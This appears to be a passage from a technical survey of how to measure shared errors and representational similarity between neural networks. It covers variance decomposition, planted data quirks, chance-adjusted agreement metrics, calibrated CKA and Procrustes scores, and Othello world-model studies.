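Some of the variation depends on the combination of sample and seed. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, split the total variance into a part due to the sample alone, a part due to the seed alone and a part due to their interaction. In their notation, with D for the data and P for the parameters' random starting values, these are V_D, V_P and V_PD. V_D is the same as Var(m(S)). Applied to shared error, their method gives four results:

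| | Different seeds | Same seed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | b² | b² + V_P |
| Same sample | b² + V_D | b² + V_D + V_P + V_PD |

The last cell is the expected squared error of a single model, since two runs with the same sample and seed give the same network. The interaction appears only in that cell. A simpler split into two parts has to assign the interaction to either the sample or the seed, and Adlam and Pennington showed that this choice can reverse the conclusion. In the model they analysed, the test error rises sharply when the network has barely enough capacity to fit its training data. The interaction causes this rise, but one two-part split attributes it to the seed and the other to the sample.

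All these formulas compare a model with its generator, so they leave out generator artefacts. In the Othello experiment that removed every game opening with C5, the generator's probability for C5 was 0, so two models that also output 0 have no error by this measure. To count the artefact, the experimenter needs a different standard, q, such as a probability of 1/4 for each of the four legal opening moves. The average error then becomes a + b, where a = p − q is the artefact. For C5, a = −0.25, so even if b is zero, the shared error is 0.0625. It stays at 0.0625 when the models train on separate samples, but falls to zero if one of them trains on games that include all four openings equally often.

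Two architectures can have different average errors, b₁ and b₂. If they train on separate samples, their expected shared error is b₁b₂, which is negative when one tends to overrate the continuation and the other to underrate it. Training on the same sample adds the covariance between their seed-averaged outputs, which measures how much the two architectures learn the same quirks of the sample.

Separate samples don't guarantee that agreement means truth, because b² remains. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* that models can agree closely without being accurate. In one of their results, two learners each combine the predictions of k randomly obtained models. The expected squared difference between the learners is at most 4(R_k − R_2k), where R_k is the average error when combining k models. Suppose that nearly all the available models are useless and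 one rare model is perfect. While k is too small for a learner to be likely to include the perfect model, doubling k hardly reduces the error, so the two learners agree closely even though both are far from the truth.

The formulas for shared error assume that the seeds are independent and that the samples are independent draws of the same size. They also assume that the experimenter chooses the test contexts without looking at the samples, since picking contexts where one sample is unusual would exaggerate its effect. Most importantly, the formulas give averages over many samples. In the numerical example, if the continuation follows 55 times out of 100 in the experimenter's one sample, both models output exactly 0.5 and their shared error is zero, though the average over samples is 0.0032.

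### Partial overlap between samples

The experimenter can also let two samples share only some of their items. In the example, if half of the 100 occurrences are common to both samples, the covariance between the two observed frequencies is half the variance of either, so the shared error is 0.0016 + 0.5 × 0.0016 = 0.0024. For a learner like this one, whose output changes in proportion to the observed frequency, shared error rises in a straight line as the overlap grows. The line starts at b², and its total rise is the effect of the sample.

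In real networks, shared errors may not rise in a straight line with overlap. Two networks that memorise any sentence they have met often enough might share few errors at low overlap, and many more once the sentences they have in common appear often enough to be memorised. Training at several levels of overlap would reveal this. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on images and text in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, and found that internal similarity generally rose with overlap.

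### Planted quirks

Natural sampling quirks are small and hard to trace to particular training examples, so an experimenter can instead plant a false regularity in a sample and see which models reproduce it.

The most careful large example of planting is a study of memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each combination of model and corpus size, they trained one model on a standard corpus and one on the same corpus with passages, biographies and test questions added. They chose at random how many times each added text appeared, from 0 to 256. They also deleted 7,540 documents that matched one of the added texts, because stray copies would have made the counts wrong.

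In natural data, repeated sentences are often easy to guess, so it is hard to tell whether a model reproduces a sentence because the corpus repeats it or because the model can guess it. Randomly assigning how often each text appears solves this problem, and the texts that appeared 0 times in Hubble show how well a model can guess without having seen them. Models in the study memorised a text better when the same number of copies appeared in a smaller corpus, so the number of copies alone is a poor measure of dose. Timing also mattered, because models could forget a text that stopped appearing partway through training.

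To adapt this method to shared errors, an experimenter could pick 200 people at random from a table of invented biographies. Sample A would give a false employer to 100 of them, and sample B to the other 100. The experimenter would then train two models on each sample. Each sample serves as a control for the other, so if the models trained on A share A's false employers but not B's, the sample caused the error.

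Planting a quirk shows that models can share a false regularity of that strength, but chance may rarely produce one as strong. In the earlier example, chance typically moves the observed frequency by about 5 percentage points. Planting enough false cases to raise it from 50% to 70% would move it by 20 points, four times as much. An experimenter who wants to know how much chance quirks matter should plant some of the size that chance usually produces.

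Planting a shared structure is also a good way to check that a measure of agreement works. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) tested its measure by planting a shared structure in known doses. Agreement between two trained models was 0.035 at dose zero and 0.691 at the full dose, compared with 0.048 and 0.160 for untrained models. Without such a test, a low score could mean either that the models have little in common or that the measure can't detect what they share.

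Researchers can trace some regularities without planting them. *idSCD* (2026) describes a method that records how strongly a trained text classifier associates each keyword with each label, then uses the whole pattern to infer whether a given dataset was part of the training mixture. But many of these associations reflect how people built and labelled the dataset, so they would count as generator artefacts as well as sampling quirks.

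### How many samples and seeds

Separating the effects of the sample and the seed takes several samples and at least two seeds for each sample. White and Cotterell trained one model per architecture on each set of sentences, so the sample and the seed changed together. That was enough to measure an average preference, but it can't show how much sharing a sample increases agreement between two models.

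Ten samples with ten seeds each give 100 models and 4,950 possible pairs, of which 450 share a sample. The pairs are not independent observations, because each model belongs to 99 of them and one odd sample affects all ten models trained on it. The margin of error therefore has to use the sample as its unit, for example by recalculating the result many times, each time with a random selection of whole samples.

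*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) deals with the same problem in MultiBERTs, a public collection of language models from 25 independent pretraining runs. The collection's makers adapted the model from each run to new tasks with five different seeds, which gives 125 models. The paper uses only one model from each run, because models that share a pretraining run are not independent.

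Adding samples therefore usually helps more than adding seeds. If the outputs roughly follow a bell curve, the variance between samples for a single context, estimated from ten samples, has a standard error of nearly half its value, however many seeds there are. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the variance takes about 33 samples. Averaging over many contexts helps, but less than their number suggests, because the estimates for all contexts come from the same samples.

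Squaring the average error of k models with separate samples overestimates b², on average, by the variance of a single model divided by k. Averaging the products of errors from pairs of different models avoids this bias.

A few extra seeds still help identify failed runs. At the largest size in PolyPythias, two of the ten runs had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusual accuracy, so a study with only two seeds could have drawn both of them.

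It is also worth checking what the seed controls. In PolyPythias, the main seeds set both the starting values and the data order, and the training program shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences. Two runs with different main seeds therefore use the same documents but cut and combine them differently. The collection also includes runs that vary only the starting values or only the data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these runs to study which kinds of text matter at each stage of training. Its results suggest that data order may cause somewhat more variation than starting values.

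### Hidden sharing

Two models trained on separate samples with different seeds can still share something the experimenter overlooked, most obviously pretrained weights. If both models start from the same network pretrained on web text, they share everything that network learned, including about chess or Othello. Training from random initial weights avoids this.

Text written by a language model can also be a hidden source of what models share. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained a "teacher" model to favour a particular animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. When teacher and student both started as copies of the same model, the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control model did in 97% of runs. The median rise in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two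 came from pretraining runs with different starting values and data order, the student beat every control in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Some preferences also passed between models with different architectures.

The overall frequencies of the numbers explain part of the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies. In the Pythia models they tested, which belong to the same family as PolyPythias, this preserved 40 to 92% of the effect between copies of the same model, compared with 5 to 36% in another family. If a language model writes or rephrases the sentences for a synthetic world, its tendencies can therefore end up in every sample. This is a generator artefact in the table's terms, and drawing fresh samples won't remove it. Sentences from a simple program are safer because the experimenter can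 inspect the program.

Tokenisers are easier to overlook. A tokeniser cuts text into the pieces that a language model reads and predicts, usually using a list of common pieces compiled from a corpus. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) compared pieces that barely made the list with pieces that barely missed it. In a small model, the same string of characters could be up to 17 times as probable if it was on the list. Two models with the same tokeniser share these distortions. If the experimenter compiles the list from sample A and also uses it for a model trained on sample B, some of A's quirks reach the second model. In board games, giving each square its own token solves the problem.

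Tuning can also make the models less independent. Experimenters often choose the learning rate and stopping point that work best on a validation set, a collection of examples kept out of training. If they tune both models on the same validation set, the choices for both will reflect its quirks. White and Cotterell gave each of their ten sets of sentences its own validation examples. New examples are easy to generate in a synthetic world, so there is little reason to reuse them.

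Arbitrary facts can test for this kind of sharing. Suppose a program gives invented people random birthdays, and the experimenter asks two models trained on separate samples about people whose birthdays appear in neither sample. If the models' guesses are unrelated and spread evenly over the year, they will match about once in 365 questions. If they match much more often, the models may have a common learning bias, such as a tendency to answer 1 January. If no such bias explains the matches, the models probably share something the experimenter meant to keep separate.

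## Measuring agreement and shared error

The birthday test works because the rate of agreement expected by chance is easy to calculate. For most questions, that rate depends on how accurate the models are and which wrong answers they tend to give, so even a high rate of agreement can be close to what chance would produce.

### Agreement on answers

Raw agreement is the fraction of questions on which two models give the same answer. It rises with accuracy even if the models have nothing else in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions, while two with 50% accuracy may agree on as few as 25%.

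Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of five-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong options, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/4 = 1%. The expected agreement is 65%.

Suppose both models are right on 70% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 7%. They agree on 77% of the questions, which is 12 points above chance. Joint correctness accounts for 6 of these points and shared error for the other 6.

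The table shows four measures for this example. R is the fraction of questions both models get right, B is the fraction both get wrong (here 10%), and W is the fraction on which they give the same wrong answer. The models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂.

| Measure | Formula | Example | Independent models | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | R + W | 0.77 | 0.65 | Whether the matching answers are right |
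| Error consistency | (R + B − c) / (1 − c), with c = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) | 0.375 | 0 | Whether the wrong answers match |
| Chance-adjusted agreement | (R + W − e) / (1 − e), with e = 0.65 here | 0.34 | 0 | Whether the excess consists of right or wrong answers |
| Rate of shared errors | W / B | 0.70 | 0.25 | How often both models are wrong |

The second and third measures divide the excess of agreement over chance by the largest possible excess. Goel and colleagues developed the third because error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

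Differences in question difficulty could produce the 6 points of joint correctness, so they don't show that the models learned the same rules. Suppose both models always get the easiest 60% of the questions right and are independently right half the time on the other 40%. Each is then right on 80% of the questions, both are right on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%, and both are wrong on 10%, as in the example. If their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, they would give the same wrong answer on 2.5% of the questions. Difficulty could therefore explain 1.5 of the 6 points of shared error. The other 4.5 need another explanation, such as a sampling quirk that makes both models more likely to choose the same wrong option.

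Without the right answers, a researcher would see only the 77% agreement rate. Even if the researcher knew that both models were 80% accurate, the rate of matching wrong answers could be anywhere from 0 to 8.5%. An unreliable answer key also makes shared errors hard to identify. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question that all four models answered with D although the key listed B. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong.

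### Chance rates for wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four-option questions, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13%. More accurate models had higher rates. This may partly be a selection effect, because the questions that two accurate models both get wrong probably include many with a tempting wrong option.

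Random choice is too low a baseline if models favour certain options. Suppose two models both get a question wrong, and C is one of its four wrong options. If each model independently picks C 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, their wrong answers match 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* accounts for this by shuffling the answers in a way that preserves how often each model gives each wrong option. In one comparison, with only 12 questions that both models got wrong, the excess agreement over this baseline was not statistically significant.

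But a common preference for option C is itself a learning bias, so subtracting this baseline removes the effect of one of the causes that the experiment is meant to detect. It's better to prevent the problem by putting the options in random order or having the models produce their own answers. In a game, where most illegal moves are implausible, the most informative baseline is often the rate of shared errors between models trained on separate samples.

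### Agreement on probabilities

A language model gives every possible continuation a probability, and comparing only the top answers discards most of this information. Goel and colleagues' full measure, CAPA, replaces R + W with the probability that answers drawn at random from the two models' distributions would match. CAPA suits questions with one right answer, but not random games. If ten legal moves are equally likely, answers drawn from two perfect models match only 10% of the time.

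Two other measures compare whole distributions, here p and q:

- Kullback–Leibler divergence: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]
- Hellinger distance: H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(p(y) q(y)))

The Hellinger distance and KL divergence are both 0 when the distributions are identical. The Hellinger distance never exceeds 1 and is the same in both directions. KL depends on the direction and is infinite if q gives zero probability to an answer that has nonzero probability under p. Differences among answers to which both models give almost no probability barely affect KL.

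Goel and colleagues give an example with two options. Two models with probabilities (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) are almost identical, even though their top answers differ. A second pair, with (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49), shares a top answer but differs greatly in confidence. Answers drawn at random from each model's probabilities would match about 50% of the time for the first pair and 51% for the second, so the match rate barely distinguishes the pairs. The Hellinger distance is 0.014 for the first pair and 0.47 for the second. The KL divergence is 0.0008 for the first pair and either 0.62 or 1.57 for the second, depending on the direction.

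A small distance between two models doesn't mean that either is right, and, as in the fish grammar, models equally far from the truth can err in opposite directions. To detect shared error, the experimenter correlates the models' deviations from the truth, e = f − p, over many contexts and continuations:

r = Σ e₁e₂ / √(Σ e₁² · Σ e₂²)

The numerator, once averaged, is the measure of shared error from the previous section. This example shows a single context:

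| Continuation | True probability | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

All three models correctly rank the first continuation highest, so comparing only their top answers shows perfect agreement and no shared error. But A and B both assign too much probability to the second continuation and too little to the third, and their deviations have a correlation of 0.94. The correlation between A's and C's deviations is −1. Sampling quirks often move a probability by only a few percentage points, which rarely changes the top answer but still affects the correlation.

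This method needs the true probabilities, not just estimates. An error in the estimate shifts both models' deviations in the same direction, which looks like shared error. In the previous section's numerical example, models with separate samples had an expected shared error of 0.0016. If the experimenter estimated p from 100 fresh observations, the estimate's variance would add 0.0025. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has the same problem when it compares models' ratings of job applicants with a person's ratings. If the person rates one applicant oddly, every model appears to err in the same direction.

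The correlation between two models' errors doesn't show how large the errors are, so researchers should also report the average product of the errors. The correlation can also be high because both models spread probability slightly too evenly across possible continuations, which makes them both underrate likely continuations and overrate unlikely ones. This is a real shared error, but it has little to do with the particular world.

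### Comparing internal representations

To compare representations, a researcher gives two models the same inputs and records the activations at a chosen layer. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, so a useful measure should not depend on it. Most measures also give the same result if the whole representation is rotated. Some go further and give the same result under any invertible linear map. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the objection that these measures count almost any two representations as equivalent when the representations have more dimensions than there are inputs.

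Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, starts with a table for each model that gives the dot product between its activations for every pair of inputs. After centring each table so that its rows and columns average zero, the researcher computes:

CKA = Σ K₁(i,j) K₂(i,j) / √(Σ K₁(i,j)² · Σ K₂(i,j)²)

Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant doesn't change its CKA score. The score depends mostly on the directions in which the activations vary a lot, so CKA can miss a difference in a direction where they vary little, even if that direction matters for the answer. Park used CKA to compare models in the map world.

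Procrustes alignment rotates or reflects one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, usually after centring both and scaling them to the same overall size. The score is the distance that remains. Researchers have used this method to compare seven Othello models. Like CKA, it does not account for how the network uses its activations. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), such measures can be insensitive to changes that greatly affect performance and highly sensitive to changes that don't.

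Another approach is to count shared nearest neighbours. If N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the sets of k inputs closest to input i in each model, the score is the average of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k. This score doesn't depend on the distances themselves or on how inputs further away are arranged. You et al. also account for distances by giving a shared neighbour less weight the more its distance from i differs between the two models.

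This score can fall if the pool of inputs grows while k stays at 10. When Shi and colleagues increased the pool from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to 14 times. For pairs of language models that differed only in their seeds, the overlap hardly changed.

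Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher takes the early layers of a sender f (up to layer i) and the late layers of a receiver g (after layer j), freezes both, and trains a simple layer T to connect them. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) writes the combined model as g₍>ⱼ₎ ∘ T ∘ f₍≤ᵢ₎. Researchers often treat good performance by this model as evidence that the two networks represent similar information.

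*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) showed that this inference can fail badly. They trained a receiver to recognise grey handwritten digits and a sender to recognise plain patches of colour, then trained a layer to connect the two, with each colour standing for a digit. The receiver had been 99.0% accurate on digits, and the stitched model was 100% accurate on colours at every layer tested. Even ten clusters of random noise worked as a sender, because the connecting layer only had to send each cluster to a place that the receiver already associated with one of the digits.

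This last experiment went beyond ordinary stitching because the connecting layer was trained on a different task from the receiver's. But Smith and colleagues also found that colour-based and shape-based models passed the ordinary stitching test when colour and shape were perfectly correlated. A stitching study should therefore include an untrained sender and a noise sender, and test the stitched model on inputs where the two cues conflict.

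Researchers can use probes to compare each model with the ground truth, such as the position on a board. If probes on two models get the same squares wrong, the models may share an internal error. The two probes should be trained on different positions, because shared training data could lead them to make the same mistakes. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also compute much of the answer itself, so researchers should compare it with a probe on an untrained network.

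### Calibrating similarity scores against chance

Unrelated representations can get high scores. Shi and colleagues give the exact average CKA after a random shuffle breaks the pairing between the two models' inputs:

Average CKA = √(d₁d₂) / (n − 1)

d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions, which are lower if a few directions account for most of the variation. With 200 effective dimensions in each model and 1,001 inputs, the average is 0.2. The chance score for nearest neighbours doesn't depend on the width of the networks. It is k / (n − 1), or about 0.01 with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs.

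Gröger and colleagues developed a general correction based on shuffling. They compute the score s for the real pairing and the scores for many random pairings, 200 in their synthetic tests, and take a high percentile of these scores as the threshold t. The calibrated score is (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t. If a study reports the best score over all pairs of layers, it has to repeat that search for each shuffle. Otherwise deeper networks score higher because they have more layers to search.

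Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's performance from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the one for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

Shi and colleagues found that calibrating the best score over all layers lets one layer with a very high effective dimension raise the threshold for the whole model, even if the best match involves a different layer. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though neither number is reliable on its own because there were only three sizes. But at a fixed layer, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families they tested. Debiased CKA, which averages zero under shuffling, also gave nearly the same trend before and after calibration.

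In a synthetic world, an experimenter can avoid much of this trouble by comparing models of the same size at a layer chosen in advance. The choice of shuffle still matters. In Othello, any two models may separate early positions from late ones, so almost any pair looks similar when compared with a baseline that shuffles all positions. Shuffling only among positions with the same number of discs gives a stricter baseline.

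Shuffling shows whether the similarity exceeds chance but not where it comes from. Two untrained networks may have similar representations because similar inputs produce similar activations, so their score measures the similarity present before training. Models trained in another world with the same symbols, such as a grammar with different rules, show how much similarity comes from training in general.

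Measured similarity also depends on the inputs. Li and colleagues tested their models both on data like the training data and on unfamiliar data, because models that are similar on one dataset aren't always as similar on another.

### When nearly equal outputs hide different representations

The theorem by Nielsen and colleagues from the first section shows why output measures can't replace these comparisons. It applies if the input vectors f(x) and answer vectors g(y) have M dimensions and there are at least M + 1 possible answers. Language models usually meet this condition easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 possible tokens and far fewer dimensions.

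For any ε > 0, there are two such models whose average KL divergence is at most ε but whose representations f(x) are not linear transformations of each other.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the construction from the first section, which shuffles the answers' directions, while increasing the length of the answer vectors from 3 to 18. KL fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the representations, which is 1 if a linear map relates them perfectly, never exceeded 0.001.

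The theorem shows that such pairs exist but doesn't show that training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another it lay between those for cars and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal. The pair therefore illustrates the rearrangement in the proof only for models with similar performance.

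Nielsen and colleagues found a more encouraging result in a synthetic experiment, where wider networks had more similar representations and also closer output distributions, as measured by a new distance the researchers had designed. They drew points on a plane from a bell-shaped distribution and labelled each point by its angle, with opposite slices of the circle sharing a label. For tasks with 4, 6, 10 and 18 labels, they trained networks of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, with 20 seeds each, and kept those with more than 90% accuracy.

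This distance compares log probabilities, so differences in the probabilities that models give to very unlikely answers count. Nielsen and colleagues proved that, under some further conditions, if the distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the models' M-dimensional representations is at most 2Mε. That dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand.

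*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler distance, measured between two models' logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) from which a model computes its probabilities. It proves that models with sufficiently close logits must have nearly linearly related representations. A small KL divergence gives a similar but weak guarantee, and only if every answer has at least some minimum probability τ. The squared distance between the logits can then be as large as 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With τ = 0.001 and a KL divergence of 0.0001, that allows a squared distance of about 19.

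This problem is especially likely in worlds with strict rules. A good Othello model gives illegal moves almost no probability, so τ is tiny. Two models could therefore arrange the illegal moves quite differently in their internal representations and still have almost the same output probabilities.

Similar representations don't guarantee similar outputs either, as Klabunde and colleagues note. The final layers of two networks can turn the same representation into different answers, so models with a high CKA score may still make different mistakes. Models that make the same illegal move may also have computed it differently. Researchers therefore have to test agreement in outputs and in representations separately.

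## Othello: same board, same games, different architectures

Researchers have compared the moves and internal representations of Othello models with several architectures. The game starts with four discs in the centre of the board, and Black moves first. Each move has to trap at least one opposing disc. A player who can't do this passes, and when neither player can move, whoever has more discs wins.

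A model receives a list of the squares played so far, such as C5, C6, and gives each of the 60 playable squares a probability of being played next. The list doesn't record which colour made each move or when a player passed, so a model that tracks the board has to infer both.

### What one architecture learns from lists of moves

Li and colleagues trained two eight-layer transformers from random initial weights, one on their championship games and the other on their random games. They counted an error whenever a model's most probable next move was illegal. The error rate was 0.01% for the model trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

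A model trained on games that never opened with C5, which left out a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of only 0.02%. Even if only a quarter of the test games opened with C5 and those games contained every error, the error rate in them would be about 0.08%. The model can't have memorised these games, so it must have learned something from the other three openings that also holds after C5.

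This is good evidence of true structure, with two reservations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some positions that follow C5 also arise from other openings. They also checked only the most probable move, so the model could have given far too little probability to many legal moves in the removed region without this counting as an error.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Two-layer probes got 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer of the random-trained model, 9.4% in the championship-trained model and about 25% in an untrained network. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% wrong even in the random-trained model.

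To test whether the model uses this information, they altered its activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out as mistakes. The model averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method also worked for boards that can't arise in legal play.

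Linear probes worked well with different labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probe accuracy on the same random-trained model rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The labels suit the task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's predictions by adding a single "mine" or "yours" direction to its activations, which worked about as well as the more complicated method of Li and colleagues.

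*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy, up to 99.5%, and finds that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer model. So the result isn't peculiar to one trained network. Comparing two models with linear probes for black and white would be misleading, because both would seem to lack a clear representation of the board when the problem was the choice of labels.

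### Seven models and their alignment scores

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven are transformers. BART, T5 and Flan-T5 have separate components for reading the input and producing the output, while the other four use a single component for both. Flan-T5 is a version of T5 with further training, so those two share an architecture.

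Yuan and Søgaard trained the models on different amounts of data from Li and colleagues' two datasets. The table shows the range of error rates across the seven models when they had no previous training on text:

| Training games | Championship | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.9–49.8% | 35.6–73.6% |
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7% | 23.7–37.8% |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6–21.2% |
| 2 million | – | 7.7–16.3% |
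| Full dataset | 3.6–5.7% | Below 0.1% |

The full datasets contain about 113,000 championship games and 23.8 million random ones, not counting the 20,000 games from each held out for validation and testing. Models pretrained on text also got below 0.1% on the full random dataset, but usually did worse than the others when trained on fewer games.

The last row is strong evidence that all seven models learned which moves are legal, or something very close to it. But it doesn't show that they agree on anything else. In random play, every legal move in a position is equally likely, so which one a model ranks first is arbitrary. If two models ranked the same move first much more often than chance, they would probably share a sampling quirk or a learning bias. Yuan and Søgaard don't report how often the models' top moves matched.

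They compared the models' internal representations using Procrustes alignment on the final layer. Their score is the average cosine similarity after alignment, which is 100% if the two models' activations point in identical directions. In the supervised version, they fitted the rotation to matching positions from 1,000 games. In the unsupervised version, they fitted it without using information about which positions matched.

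Yuan and Søgaard report scores for seven pairs of models, ranging from 73 to 97% for models trained on random games and from 69 to 96% for models trained on championship games. They conclude that the models converge on shared knowledge of the game and consider this more direct evidence of a world model than the earlier probing results.

The alignment scores are weaker evidence than they look because Yuan and Søgaard measured them on models trained on only 20,000 games, not on the models that had almost perfect accuracy. On random games, the moves these models ranked highest were illegal 24 to 38% of the time, so their representations didn't share a full knowledge of the rules. Alignment also didn't rise with accuracy. The average supervised score was 82% for both datasets, although the average error rate was 15% on championship games and 31% on random ones.

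The scores also lack a chance baseline. Yuan and Søgaard didn't align untrained models or shuffle the positions to see what score unrelated representations would get. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) show in *MetaOthello* how high such a baseline can be. They trained single transformers on mixtures of two Othello-like games and used Procrustes alignment to compare the probe directions for the two boards. Even shuffled probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.68 after alignment, compared with 0.03 before. With only 192 directions to match (three for each of 64 squares) in a space of 512 dimensions, the rotation had enough freedom to bring even shuffled probes into close alignment.

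The baseline for Yuan and Søgaard's scores would be different, because they aligned activations from many positions instead of probe directions. But if it happened to be 0.68 too, the calibration formula in the previous section would change their range for random games from 0.73–0.97 to 0.14–0.91. It is also hard to explain why BART and Mistral scored 97% on random games without matched positions and only 79% with them, since matched positions should make alignment easier.

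Yuan and Søgaard don't say whether every model received the same 20,000 games. If they did, the models could share sampling quirks, which would be plentiful in such a small sample. Even if the games differed, they came from the same generator, and the models had broadly similar designs. The alignment could therefore come from the rules, the sample, the generator, a learning bias common to transformers, or simple features of the input, such as the number of moves played.

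### Different histories that lead to one board

A model can have a low error rate on the next move without keeping track of the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simple game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Every column that isn't full is a legal move. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board. Its predictions are still legal in more than 99% of positions, and two such models would agree with each other perfectly.

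Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether a model treats different histories alike when they lead to the same position. They applied this test to the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained:

1. They simulated 1,000 random games and picked a board that at least two games had reached by different sequences of moves.
2. They had the model continue the first sequence to the end of the game 30 times, using only moves to which it gave a probability above 1%.
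3. They checked whether the model also gave every one of those moves a probability above 1% after the second sequence. A single exception counted as a failure.

The random-trained model passed the first test for 98% of the boards, and the championship-trained model passed for almost none. A second test measures whether a model distinguishes different boards. The random-trained model found essentially all of the sampled continuations that are legal from one board but not another, while the championship-trained model found 27%.

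The first test probably exaggerates the difference between the models. A model trained on championship games gives many weak moves a probability near the 1% threshold, so a small change can push one below it. This rarely happens with a model trained on random games, which gives most legal moves far more than 1%. The test boards also came from random games, so many were positions that experts would rarely reach.

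The detour test is easier to interpret. Vafa and colleagues had each model play complete games, but sometimes replaced its chosen move with another legal one, picked either at random or because the model considered it the least likely. The table shows the proportion of games that contained no illegal moves:

| Chance of a detour at each move | Championship, random detours | Championship, least likely move | Random-trained, random detours | Random-trained, least likely move |
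|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each of 60 moves, about 45% of games contain at least one. The championship-trained model made no illegal moves without detours, so its 30 to 34% failure rate means that it failed in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the games with a detour.

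The random-trained model's success is hard to reconcile with another result from Yuan and Søgaard. When they had models trained on the full random dataset generate two moves in a row, 2.8 to 5.5% of the attempts failed, even without pretraining on text. At that rate, even the best model would complete fewer than half of its games without an illegal move. The two studies used different models and may have generated or scored the second move differently.

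The championship-trained model's failure seems to be an artefact of how its training games were generated, since expert games contain few of the positions that follow bad but legal moves. Two championship-trained models could therefore agree closely, even if they were trained on separate samples, without either having learned rules that hold outside expert play.

But the two models also differ in how much data they had. Li and colleagues trained one on about 112,000 championship games and the other on 20 million random games. Yuan and Søgaard's models, trained on 200,000 random games, still made illegal predictions at least 13.6% of the time. A model trained on only 112,000 random games would therefore almost certainly also fail the detour test, so we can't tell from the Othello results alone how much of the failure comes from expert play.

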